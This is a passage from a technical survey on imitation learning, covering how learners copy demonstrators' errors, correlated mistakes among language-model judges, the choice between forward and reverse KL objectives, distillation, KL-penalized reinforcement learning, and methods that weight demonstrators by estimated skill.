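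The interface used to teach a robot can greatly affect how well it learns. In DAgger, a widely used training method, the robot runs its current policy and a person then labels what it should have done at each moment. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared this after-the-fact correction with ordinary remote control. Ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student began with 20 demonstrations on a game controller, then trained one policy by adding 40 more. To train another, the student watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and used a mouse to mark the movements it should have made. The remote-control policies succeeded in about 60% of tests and the corrected ones in about 40%.

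Five of the students later steered the robot again and then tried to enter the same movements through the correction interface. The two sets of movements had a correlation of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) concluded that correction after the fact may add systematic noise to a person's guidance. They explain that someone steering a robot constantly adjusts to what it does, whereas someone marking a video has to imagine the effect of each movement.

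The evidence that this error is systematic is indirect. Random slips of the mouse would also lower the correlation. In the 2016 simulations, Laskey and colleagues gave the learner random labels 30% of the time, and both methods still matched a perfect supervisor with enough data, but sixty demonstrations may not have been enough for such slips to average out. The 2016 paper also tested a second explanation. The robot's failures took it into positions that people rarely reach when they steer well, and the right movements there, such as backing up, may be harder to learn. Each policy also learned from only one student, so even a habit unique to that student would not have averaged out. To settle the matter, several people could respond to the same frozen scenes through both interfaces, twice each. If their responses differed between the interfaces in the same direction for most people, that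 difference would be a shared error.

### Errors the learner can predict

The most direct experiments on error structure used language models as both demonstrators and learners. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that problem, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, and defined

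performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would recover nothing.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supplied the labels. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer. The researchers suspected that the structure of the supervisor's errors mattered, and tested this with artificial errors.

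They first built a case in which the student could reproduce every error. They ran science questions through a language model and recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a simple classifier that received only the first part of the list, and the student was the same kind of classifier but received the whole list. The student could therefore learn to copy the supervisor exactly, and it nearly did. It was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and its predictions matched the supervisor's labels far more often than those labels were correct.

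Next they took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the first supervisor's, so nothing in a question indicated whether its label had been flipped. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to labels that already contained a supervisor's learnable errors, which made the labels less accurate than that supervisor. The students were about as accurate as the supervisor. They had removed the random errors and kept the learnable ones, as expected of an imitator that averages.

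The researchers then repeated the comparison on ordinary language tasks with six kinds of error, all at the same error rate. One set of labels came from a real small model, and another had random flips. In each of the other four, the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which a well-trained large model was least sure, or those it got right most confidently. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely, and so did the course of training. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout. With a real model's errors, they often improved at first and then got worse as they began to learn the errors. This decline came much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions, which is a very easy rule to learn.

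The last experiment made imitation trivial. The researchers added a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could read off the label it had to predict. The average share of the gap recovered fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the same tasks without the sentence.

A learner copies errors to the extent that it can predict them. In behaviour cloning, a policy that can predict when the demonstrator will make a mistake gets a lower training loss by making the same mistake. Developers can therefore check the recorded inputs as well as the demonstrators. If the inputs contain a clue to the demonstrator's next action, such as a note or a previous command, the policy can use it to reproduce mistakes it might otherwise have averaged out.

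A more capable learner should be able to predict more of the demonstrators' errors, so it may also copy more of them. The 2023 results are mixed. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the mistakes of other, smaller models from limited data. They warn that future models may be much better at imitating people, because their training data contains so much human writing and so many human mistakes. The chess network Maia-2, trained on human games, can reproduce the blunders typical of a given rating, which shows that a network can learn human errors in some detail if it has enough examples. A developer who moves to a larger model or data set should therefore not assume that the same errors will still cancel out.

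Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, later made the result more precise by analysing a case simple enough to solve exactly. A teacher fits a linear equation to noisy data, with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small, and a student fits its own equation to the teacher's outputs with the same type of penalty. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, its coefficients contain noise, and the student's penalty can remove some of it. If the teacher's penalty was at or above the best value, the student can never do better, because it can only shrink the coefficients further. These two cases correspond loosely to random and systematic error. A student whose penalty suits the task better can still outperform a well-tuned teacher, so a learner can correct a systematic error when it has something the teacher lacked.

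Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern in real language models. They trained 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 tasks and measured beforehand how similar the two models' mistakes were. The more similar the mistakes, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after accounting for differences in accuracy between the two models. A student that already makes the same mistakes as its supervisor is unlikely to depart from the supervisor's wrong labels.

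### Language models as demonstrators

Developers often train a language model on text or verdicts from other models. These demonstrators are easier to audit than people, because a model can face exactly the same situation any number of times without remembering it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer every question in ten sets of benchmarks five times, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer.

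Such counts need a baseline, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. The measure that Goel and colleagues use is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on about 81% of them. If these two agree on 90%, κ is 0.09/0.19, or a little under one half. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers.

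Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler count. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

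Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Such judgments often become training data. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges by the formula for correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

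Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, higher than the 0.1–0.3 it cites for human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from events that nobody could foresee, which count as errors for every forecaster.

Average correlations can also understate the problem. If three demonstrators are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, they might never all be wrong together, or they might all be wrong in a quarter of situations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves in general that pairwise correlations do not determine how often everyone fails. In Chen's tests, 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations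 predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A data set built from all 67 models' answers would contain no correct demonstration for those problems, so an audit should count joint failures directly.

Several obvious ways of making model demonstrators more independent do little. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, judges given different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges given the same style. Two copies of a model that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as different versions of Google's Gemini did. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on one data set, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with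 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second data set, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did better.

Tieman and Markou tested whether the models' writing could show how independent their errors were. Differences in meaning between two models' answers to open-ended prompts barely predicted whether the models would fail together on other tasks. Differences in text patterns, measured by how much a compression program could shorten one answer by using another, were more useful. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The correction also removes the errors that models share because some wrong answers are generally tempting. That makes sense for comparing pairs of models, but an imitator learns a tempting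 wrong answer like any other, so a developer assessing training data needs the uncorrected rate as well.

These findings cast doubt on the common practice of cleaning model-written training data by keeping only the examples on which several models agree. This filter removes scattered mistakes but keeps shared ones, so the surviving examples look more trustworthy than they are. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had answered repeatedly. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually gave it consistently across runs. The sample is small, and some of the questions may themselves have been faulty.

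Another model may also be a poor independent standard. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers that differed from its own. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

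Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate each model's accuracy and find the mistakes the models share. The set can contain some errors. When they corrupted up to a tenth of the trusted answers, their estimate of the average error correlation moved only from 0.21 to 0.23. It is also important to examine the mistakes themselves, because errors concentrated in a subgroup of judges can make majority decisions worse even while the measured correlation falls.

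The developer should also audit the trained imitator, with the same randomness it will have in use. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modified teacher models to end a list one item early about 20% of the time. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' outputs made the same mistake at about the same rate. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the teachers and one family of students produced complete lists. A test that used only this setting would have missed the error in these models.

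## Choosing a training objective

Suppose an audit shows that the demonstrators split into two groups in some situation, and that one group handles it badly. What an imitator learns from them depends partly on its training objective, the quantity that training minimises. With some imitators, objectives other than the one used in behaviour cloning produce a different policy from the same demonstrations.

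### Three measures of mismatch

For a single situation, let p(a) be the share of demonstrations that contain action a, and let π(a) be the probability that the imitator gives to that action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much two such distributions differ. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

forward KL = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / π(a)]

reverse KL = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / p(a)]

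The sums run over all actions. Forward KL is an average over the demonstrators' actions, and reverse KL is an average over the imitator's own actions. Both are zero if the imitator matches the demonstrators exactly, and positive otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the halfway mixture m(a) = [p(a) + π(a)] / 2:

Jensen–Shannon = ½ Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / m(a)] + ½ Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / m(a)]

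Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL. Splitting the logarithm shows why:

forward KL = Σ p(a) ln p(a) − Σ p(a) ln π(a)

The first sum depends only on the demonstrators, so training cannot change it. The remaining term, the average of −ln π(a) over the demonstrated actions, is the penalty in behaviour cloning. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give the same derivation for a whole task, where the average also runs over the situations in the recordings.

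Forward and reverse KL penalise different mistakes. Suppose the demonstrators take an action 30% of the time and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. That action adds 0.3 × ln 300, or about 1.7, to forward KL, and the penalty grows without limit as the imitator's probability approaches zero. The same action adds almost nothing to reverse KL, which weights each action by the imitator's probability. If the two probabilities are swapped, the action adds about 1.7 to reverse KL and almost nothing to forward KL.

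A *mode* is a peak of a distribution, here an action or style of action that many demonstrations share. Forward KL is *mode-covering*, which means that minimizing it trains the imitator to give some probability to everything the demonstrators did, even if the imitator then also does things they never did. Reverse KL is *mode-seeking*. It heavily penalizes actions the demonstrators rarely took, and the imitator may ignore some of their modes to avoid those actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), so neither missing a demonstrated action nor taking a rarely demonstrated one can dominate it as they can the KL divergences.

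### Steering around an obstacle

Suppose drivers approach an obstacle at position 0, and 70% steer left to −1 and 30% steer right to +1. Within each group, the steering varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The imitator's policy is a single bell curve, and training sets its centre μ and spread σ.

Under forward KL, training minimises the average over the demonstrations of ln σ + (a − μ)² / 2σ². The best centre is the mean of the demonstrated actions, 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. The best σ² is their variance around that mean:

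0.1² + 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.85

This gives a spread of about 0.92. If the obstacle fills the space from −0.5 to 0.5, fewer than one demonstration in a million would hit it. An imitator that draws its actions from this curve would hit it 38% of the time, and one that always steers to the centre of the curve would hit it every time.

Under reverse KL, the best curve is centred at −1 with a spread of 0.1. Wherever this imitator acts, the demonstrators' density is 0.7 times its own, so the divergence is ln (1/0.7), or about 0.36. A curve with the same spread centred at +1 has a divergence of ln (1/0.3), or about 1.20.

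| Imitator's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre −0.4, spread 0.92 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.40 |
| Centre −1, spread 0.1 | 59 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Centre +1, spread 0.1 | 139 | 1.20 | 0.34 |

Training with reverse KL can also stop at the worse of the two peaks. If it starts near +1, all the imitator's actions fall near +1, and any small change increases the divergence. To reach −1, a curve of the same width would have to pass over the obstacle, where its divergence is about 43.

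The crash at −0.4 results from both forward KL and the assumption that the policy is a bell curve. An imitator that minimises absolute error instead of squared error predicts the median action, which is −0.94 here and safely to the left. Minimising absolute error still minimises forward KL, but for a curve with a sharper peak and fatter tails. In this example, changing the assumed shape of the policy helps almost as much as reversing the divergence.

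### When one group is wrong

Suppose that one side of the obstacle is a dead end, and the drivers who choose it are incompetent. If they are the 30% on the right, reverse KL removes their mistake, provided training finds the better peak. If they are the 70% on the left, the imitator with the lowest reverse KL makes the mistake every time. It does worse than an exact copy of the drivers, which would choose the correct side 30% of the time. An imitator that gets stuck at +1 would avoid the dead end only by luck.

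As with choosing the most likely action, the good drivers only need to be the largest group for minimizing reverse KL to recover their behavior. Suppose they make up 30% of the drivers, and the other 70% split evenly among seven wrong directions, all well apart from one another. A policy that matches the good drivers' mode has a reverse KL of 1.20, compared with ln 10, or 2.30, for one that matches any wrong mode.

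However, minimising reverse KL and choosing the most likely action can select different modes. When the imitator's curve can match the width of any group, minimising reverse KL selects the group with the most drivers. The most likely action is at the highest peak, which can belong to a smaller group if its actions vary less. If the 30% on the right had a spread of 0.03 instead of 0.1, their peak would be higher than the majority's (0.3/0.03 = 10, against 0.7/0.1 = 7). Lowering the temperature of a policy that matched the data would then move it to the right, while minimising reverse KL would still select the left.

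Reverse KL also preserves the tremor and any bias within the chosen mode. The imitator at −1 keeps the group's spread of 0.1, and if everyone in that group passes too close to the obstacle, so will the imitator. None of the three objectives has a term for whether an action was good, so identifying the better group requires other evidence, such as estimates of each demonstrator's skill.

### An imitator that can match the data

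So far the imitator could not represent two peaks. If its policy instead combines two bell curves with adjustable weights, it can match the drivers exactly, with 70% of its probability on the left and 30% on the right. Forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are all zero for this policy and no other, so the three objectives have the same best policy, which copies both groups in proportion.

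GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* with a target that has several peaks. A single bell curve covers all the peaks under forward KL and concentrates on one under reverse KL, but a policy with a separate adjustable probability for each option approximates the whole target under either. Two papers on training language models also attribute the typical failure of forward KL to limited capacity. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) notes that a model less expressive than the one it imitates may settle on an average, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that such a model may spread its probability too widely.

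Even with a flexible imitator, the choice of objective can affect whether training reaches the common optimum. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how strongly each objective adjusts the score from which a model computes an action's probability. For forward KL, the adjustment is proportional to π(a) − p(a). For reverse KL, it is proportional to

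π(a) × (ln [π(a) / p(a)] − reverse KL)

Suppose the only actions are left and right, and the imitator gives right a probability of 0.001 although 30% of drivers choose it. The formulas give an adjustment towards right of about 0.3 under forward KL and 0.006 under reverse KL. The reverse KL adjustment is about a fiftieth as large, and it shrinks further as the imitator's probability of choosing right falls. An imitator trained with reverse KL may therefore fail to recover a missing mode in a realistic amount of training, even though recovering it would reduce the divergence to zero.

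The available data also limit the choice of objective. Behaviour cloning needs only the recorded actions, because forward KL is an average over them. Minimising reverse KL requires the probability that the demonstrators would take each of the imitator's own actions, including many that were never recorded. A developer must either estimate these probabilities or use demonstrators that can report them.

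### The experiments of 2019

Two groups of researchers compared these objectives in 2019. Both estimated the divergences by training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrators' situation-action pairs from the imitator's. An ideal classifier's odds that a pair came from the demonstrators equal the pair's frequency among the demonstrators divided by its frequency for the imitator, and these odds can be used to calculate the imitator's reward. A reward equal to the logarithm of the odds minimises reverse KL, while other functions of the odds minimise other divergences. The imitator has to practise in the real or simulated environment, and the classifier keeps learning as the imitator changes.

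Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argued that an imitator often needs to learn only one of the demonstrators' modes. In their simplest test, an expert chose between actions *a* and *b* with equal probability and never chose *c*. The imitator was limited to three fixed policies, one that chose *a*, one that chose *b*, and one that mixed all three actions. When the researchers calculated the exact divergences, reverse KL was lowest for the policy that chose *a*, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were lowest for the mixture, even though it included *c*. On a three-by-three grid with an undesirable central square, minimizing reverse KL again led to a policy that followed one of the expert's routes, while minimizing either of the other two divergences led to a policy that interpolated between the routes.

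Both tests limited the policies available, so they support only the claim about restricted imitators. The same paper's larger experiments used simulated robots, but their demonstrations came from a program with only one mode. Reverse KL reached higher scores than Jensen–Shannon on three of the six robots and similar scores on the others. Neither method trained reliably on its own, so the researchers also mixed the true reward into the training signal with a weight of 20%. These results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when demonstrators disagree.

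Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why classifier-based methods needed far fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning. These methods use more mode-seeking divergences than behaviour cloning does. They also reward the imitator for visiting the same situations as the demonstrators, whereas behaviour cloning only matches the demonstrators' actions in the situations they visited. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a classifier-based method that still matches the visited situations but minimises forward KL, which is not mode-seeking.

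The forward-KL method did about as well as the reverse-KL method, and both far outperformed behaviour cloning. With four demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, behaviour cloning scored 82, the reverse-KL method 6,024 and the forward-KL method 6,607. Most of the gain therefore comes from matching the situations the demonstrator visited. The researchers concluded that their results neither supported nor refuted a benefit from mode-seeking, and that testing for one would require demonstrations with several modes.

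The two papers also disagree about how to class Jensen–Shannon. Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with the more mode-seeking divergences, while Ke and colleagues call it mode-covering in their introduction but later say that it can behave either way. The formula supports this later claim. In the steering example, Jensen–Shannon is much lower for the narrow curve at −1 than for the broad one. In the test with three actions, it is lower for the mixture than for a policy that always chooses *a*, but only when the mixture picks the wrong action *c* less than half the time. A developer who uses this divergence, for instance through the popular method GAIL, therefore cannot assume that the imitator will settle on one mode.

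### Robot policies with several modes

Many recent robot policies can represent several modes. Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise and refine it over several steps into an action, so different noise can lead to different actions in the same situation. According to *MOSS* (2026), random sampling largely determines which mode the robot carries out under existing policies of this kind. In the steering example, such a policy would choose the minority's side about 30% of the time, whether or not that side was a dead end. *MOSS* proposes a way to give each mode its own region of the starting noise. This makes the choice of mode more stable, but someone still has to know which mode is better.

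Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested a surgical robot on grasping tissue, a task they designed to have two valid modes. A policy that predicted a single action averaged the two modes and never succeeded. Another policy, which could have represented both modes but collapsed to one during training, succeeded in 85% of attempts. This supports the argument that one mode can be enough, at least when all the modes are good.

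Representing several modes can also be difficult. Datres and colleagues prove that a policy which changes its action only gradually as the noise changes cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated modes. A policy that covers the modes must either switch abruptly between them or sometimes produce actions in between. In two simulated navigation tasks with 16 modes each, policies covered nearly all the modes but succeeded only 37–52% of the time. The steering imitator hits the obstacle if it produces an action in between, so the developer should test how often that happens as well as how often it chooses each side.

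Some policies represent the choice of mode with a hidden variable, and a penalty limits how much information that variable carries. When Datres and colleagues increased the penalty, the policies lost information about which mode was demonstrated, and their success rate fell towards zero. The researchers think the default penalty in ACT, a widely used method for training robots, is probably strong enough to leave only one mode. A policy can therefore learn fewer modes than it could represent.

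Representing multiple modes of action in the same situation may matter less on common robot benchmarks than researchers expected. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) used the same network designs to compare flow policies with policies that predict a single action, across 28 benchmarks. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks, which demanded high precision. Even in situations chosen for their ambiguity, the flow policies' actions formed one cluster. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95% on a pushing task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. Datres and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the demonstrations. They estimate an average of 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation on five standard benchmarks, compared with up to 2.3 in their tissue-grasping data.

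Pan and colleagues suggest that the recordings are too sparse to show many conflicts. A camera image or a full description of a robot's joints contains so many numbers that two demonstrators rarely record nearly the same situation. Both kinds of policy then learn to switch between actions in response to small changes in the situation.

If every driver in the steering example starts from a slightly different place, a flexible imitator may learn to go left from one starting point and right from another a few centimetres away. It would reproduce the incompetent drivers' choices near the places where they made them, turning random choices into predictable ones, even though no two drivers in the data disagree in the same situation. Testing the imitator from a single starting point could miss the problem, so a developer should vary the starting point in small steps and look for sudden changes in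 behaviour.

### Distilling language models

*Distillation* is imitation learning in which one model, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher is the demonstrator, and each action is a choice of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Because the teacher outputs a probability for every possible token, a developer can calculate reverse KL without training a classifier.

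The developer also has to choose whether the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, or writes its own text and learns what the teacher would have done at each point. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes reverse KL as a common choice when the student writes the text, and also mentions mixtures of the two divergences. Developers usually change the divergence and the source of the text together, so it is hard to tell which one causes an improvement.

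Piskorz and colleagues tested the two choices separately. In their main experiments, they distilled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Forward KL gave an average accuracy of 71–73% with either source of text and either of two learning rates. Reverse KL gave 35–72% and was much more sensitive to the learning rate. In a more detailed test on arithmetic, reverse KL also worked better with text that the student favoured. The best results were nearly the same for both sources of text, at 72% with the student's and 73% with the teacher's.

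Forward KL also preserved more variety. When two students were about equally accurate on a single attempt at an arithmetic puzzle, the one trained with forward KL was more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. Training on the student's own text raised accuracy on a harder version of the puzzle by 10–15% under either divergence. The students were small and the answers were mostly short. In a single run with longer mathematical solutions, reverse KL on the student's own text did best.

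One test in the same paper is indirectly relevant to which errors an imitator copies. The researchers instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student did the same. Students trained with forward KL, or on the teacher's text, switched almost completely to Spanish. A student trained with reverse KL on its own text mostly kept to English. The researchers suggest that once the student had started in English, the teacher also gave high probability to continuing in English, so the student could do well on the objective without ever trying Spanish.

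Reasoning in Spanish is a habit rather than an error, but the explanation suggests that this combination might filter out an error only if the student starts without it and the teacher accepts the correct alternative once the student has begun it. A teacher that is confidently wrong whatever the student writes would fail the second condition. The method could also prevent a student from learning a useful habit that it lacks.

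Reverse KL does not always make a student more selective. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that when a teacher's probabilities are nearly flat, both reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon become equivalent to forward KL. The student may then spread its probability more widely than the teacher does, although this did not happen on average in the paper's language-model experiments with reverse KL. If demonstrators disagree so much that no action stands out, changing the divergence is unlikely to reveal the right action.

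### Adding a reward

After imitation, developers often continue training with a reward for good results. To stop the policy from changing too much, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with, called the reference policy:

average reward − β × KL

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL can again be forward or reverse. (The same penalty can serve as a safety measure if the reference is a policy that people trust.)

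It is tempting to assume that a reverse-KL penalty makes the policy collapse to one mode and a forward-KL penalty keeps all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not follow. Under a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

where π_ref is the reference policy and R(a) is the reward for action a. Under a forward-KL penalty, it is β × π_ref(a) / (Λ − R(a)), where Λ is a constant larger than every reward and chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The number of modes that survive depends mostly on the strength of the penalty, the differences in reward and the reference probabilities. The paper also shows that training with a forward-KL penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL towards some fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering modes need not carry over.

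The steering example shows how this affects an error that most demonstrators make. In that example, 70% of the drivers went left. Suppose the reference policy copies them exactly, and that going left earns a reward of 0.9 while going right earns 1. The table gives the probability that the best policy goes right.

| Penalty strength β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
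| 0.1 | 54% | 55% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% | 93% |

With a strong penalty, the policy still mostly follows the majority. As the penalty weakens, even a small difference in reward can outweigh it under either divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value of β, the penalty strength. At that value, with a reverse-KL penalty, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two actions by more than 10⁴³. Both kinds of penalty can therefore produce a policy with a single mode. The later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more careful, saying that the divergence helps determine both the target policy and how training approaches it.

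Other researchers explain the loss of variety differently. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the mode-seeking character of reverse KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting the loss. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty leads to collapse when the model cannot represent the ideal policy, so limited capacity matters here too. These accounts are partly compatible, because a policy can lose a mode when the best policy lacks it or when training fails to find a best policy that has it.

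Direct comparisons do not favour one direction of KL either. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL in a mathematical reasoning test in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which suggests that forward KL kept the model's choices too varied. Forward KL worked clearly better in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), where the reference was an imperfect modification of the current policy and reverse KL forced the model to follow it too closely.

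A reward can correct the majority's mistake only if it is higher for the right action than for the mistake. If an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for passing the obstacle on either side, the best policy under either penalty keeps the drivers' 70-to-30 split at every value of β, so weakening the penalty does not correct the error.

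## Weighting demonstrators by estimated skill

A developer who knew that one group of drivers was incompetent could give their demonstrations less weight or leave them out. Usually nobody has rated the demonstrators, so several methods estimate each person's skill from the recordings while training the policy. Without labels for good and bad actions, each method depends on an assumption about what mistakes look like, and it can be relied on to remove only mistakes that fit that assumption.

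### What counts as a mistake

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every demonstrator aims at the right action and misses by a random amount. In the gripper example, demonstrator i gives the command a* + e_i, and each person's errors average zero. People differ only in the spread of their errors. The method estimates one spread per person and divides each squared error by that person's variance, so a steady demonstrator counts for more than a shaky one. It infers a reward that would explain the actions, rather than copying them directly, and the imitator then practises in simulation to earn that reward.

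In a test with ten simulated demonstrators whose errors followed a bell curve, VILD ranked the demonstrators correctly by skill, though its estimates were less accurate for the least skilled. On one simulated running robot, it scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the next-best method.

Tangkaratt and colleagues justify the bell curve as a reasonable model of human movement. It fits random errors, such as a tremor, but not systematic ones, such as a habit of overshooting. Suppose operator A always moves the gripper about 6 mm too far, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, while operator B is right on average but has a standard deviation of 10 mm. The plain average of their commands is off by 3 mm. The value that best fits VILD's assumption is off by about 5.8 mm, because under that assumption the more consistent operator counts as the more skilled one.

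*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It treats the data as a mixture of one good and one bad behaviour, and the bad one can be entirely systematic. The method does not need a record of who gave each demonstration. It trains a classifier to separate the two behaviours, with a penalty chosen so that mislabelled examples do not change which classifier is best. However, more than half of the data must be good. If 70% of the drivers steer into a dead end, the method has no basis for favouring the other 30%.

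Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, brought back the demonstrators' identities. Their method, ILEED, gives each demonstrator an *expertise level*, α, the estimated probability that the person follows the good policy instead of choosing at random. If there are m possible actions, ILEED assumes that demonstrator i acts according to

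π_i(a | s) = α_i(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − α_i(s)) / m

where π* is the good policy. A demonstrator who is not following the good policy picks uniformly from all the actions, and so is sometimes right by luck. With four actions, one of them right, and an expertise level of 0.6, the demonstrator takes the right action 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. For quantities such as a gripper movement, low expertise widens the spread around the good action, much as in VILD.

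Training adjusts the policy and the expertise levels together to make the recordings as probable as possible. When someone's estimated expertise is near zero, the policy hardly affects the probability of that person's actions, so those actions have little effect on the trained policy. If every expertise level is fixed at 1, ILEED reduces to behaviour cloning. If all the demonstrators have identical policies, ILEED fits the data no better than behaviour cloning.

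The expertise level can also vary with the situation. In one test, three simulated demonstrators were each perfect at one task and acted randomly 90% of the time on two others. The best demonstrator scored 0.58 on average, while ILEED scored 0.80. In a chess endgame test, ILEED's expertise estimates ranked five groups of players correctly, though it did not have their ratings.

The results on Square are harder to interpret. The table compares ILEED with a version of behaviour cloning that remembers recent situations.

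| Operators in the training data | Behaviour cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| The two inexperienced | 39% | 47% |
| The two adequate | 45% | 53% |
| The two experienced | 66% | 73% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 73% | 77% |
| All six | 78% | 78% |

The gain was largest within pairs of operators whom the robomimic team had rated alike, and it disappeared when the data came from all six operators. If it came from distinguishing skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should have been largest when the data contained both. This is not decisive, because larger data sets also leave less room for improvement and each figure averages only three training runs. Still, the table is only weak evidence that ILEED identified the better operators.

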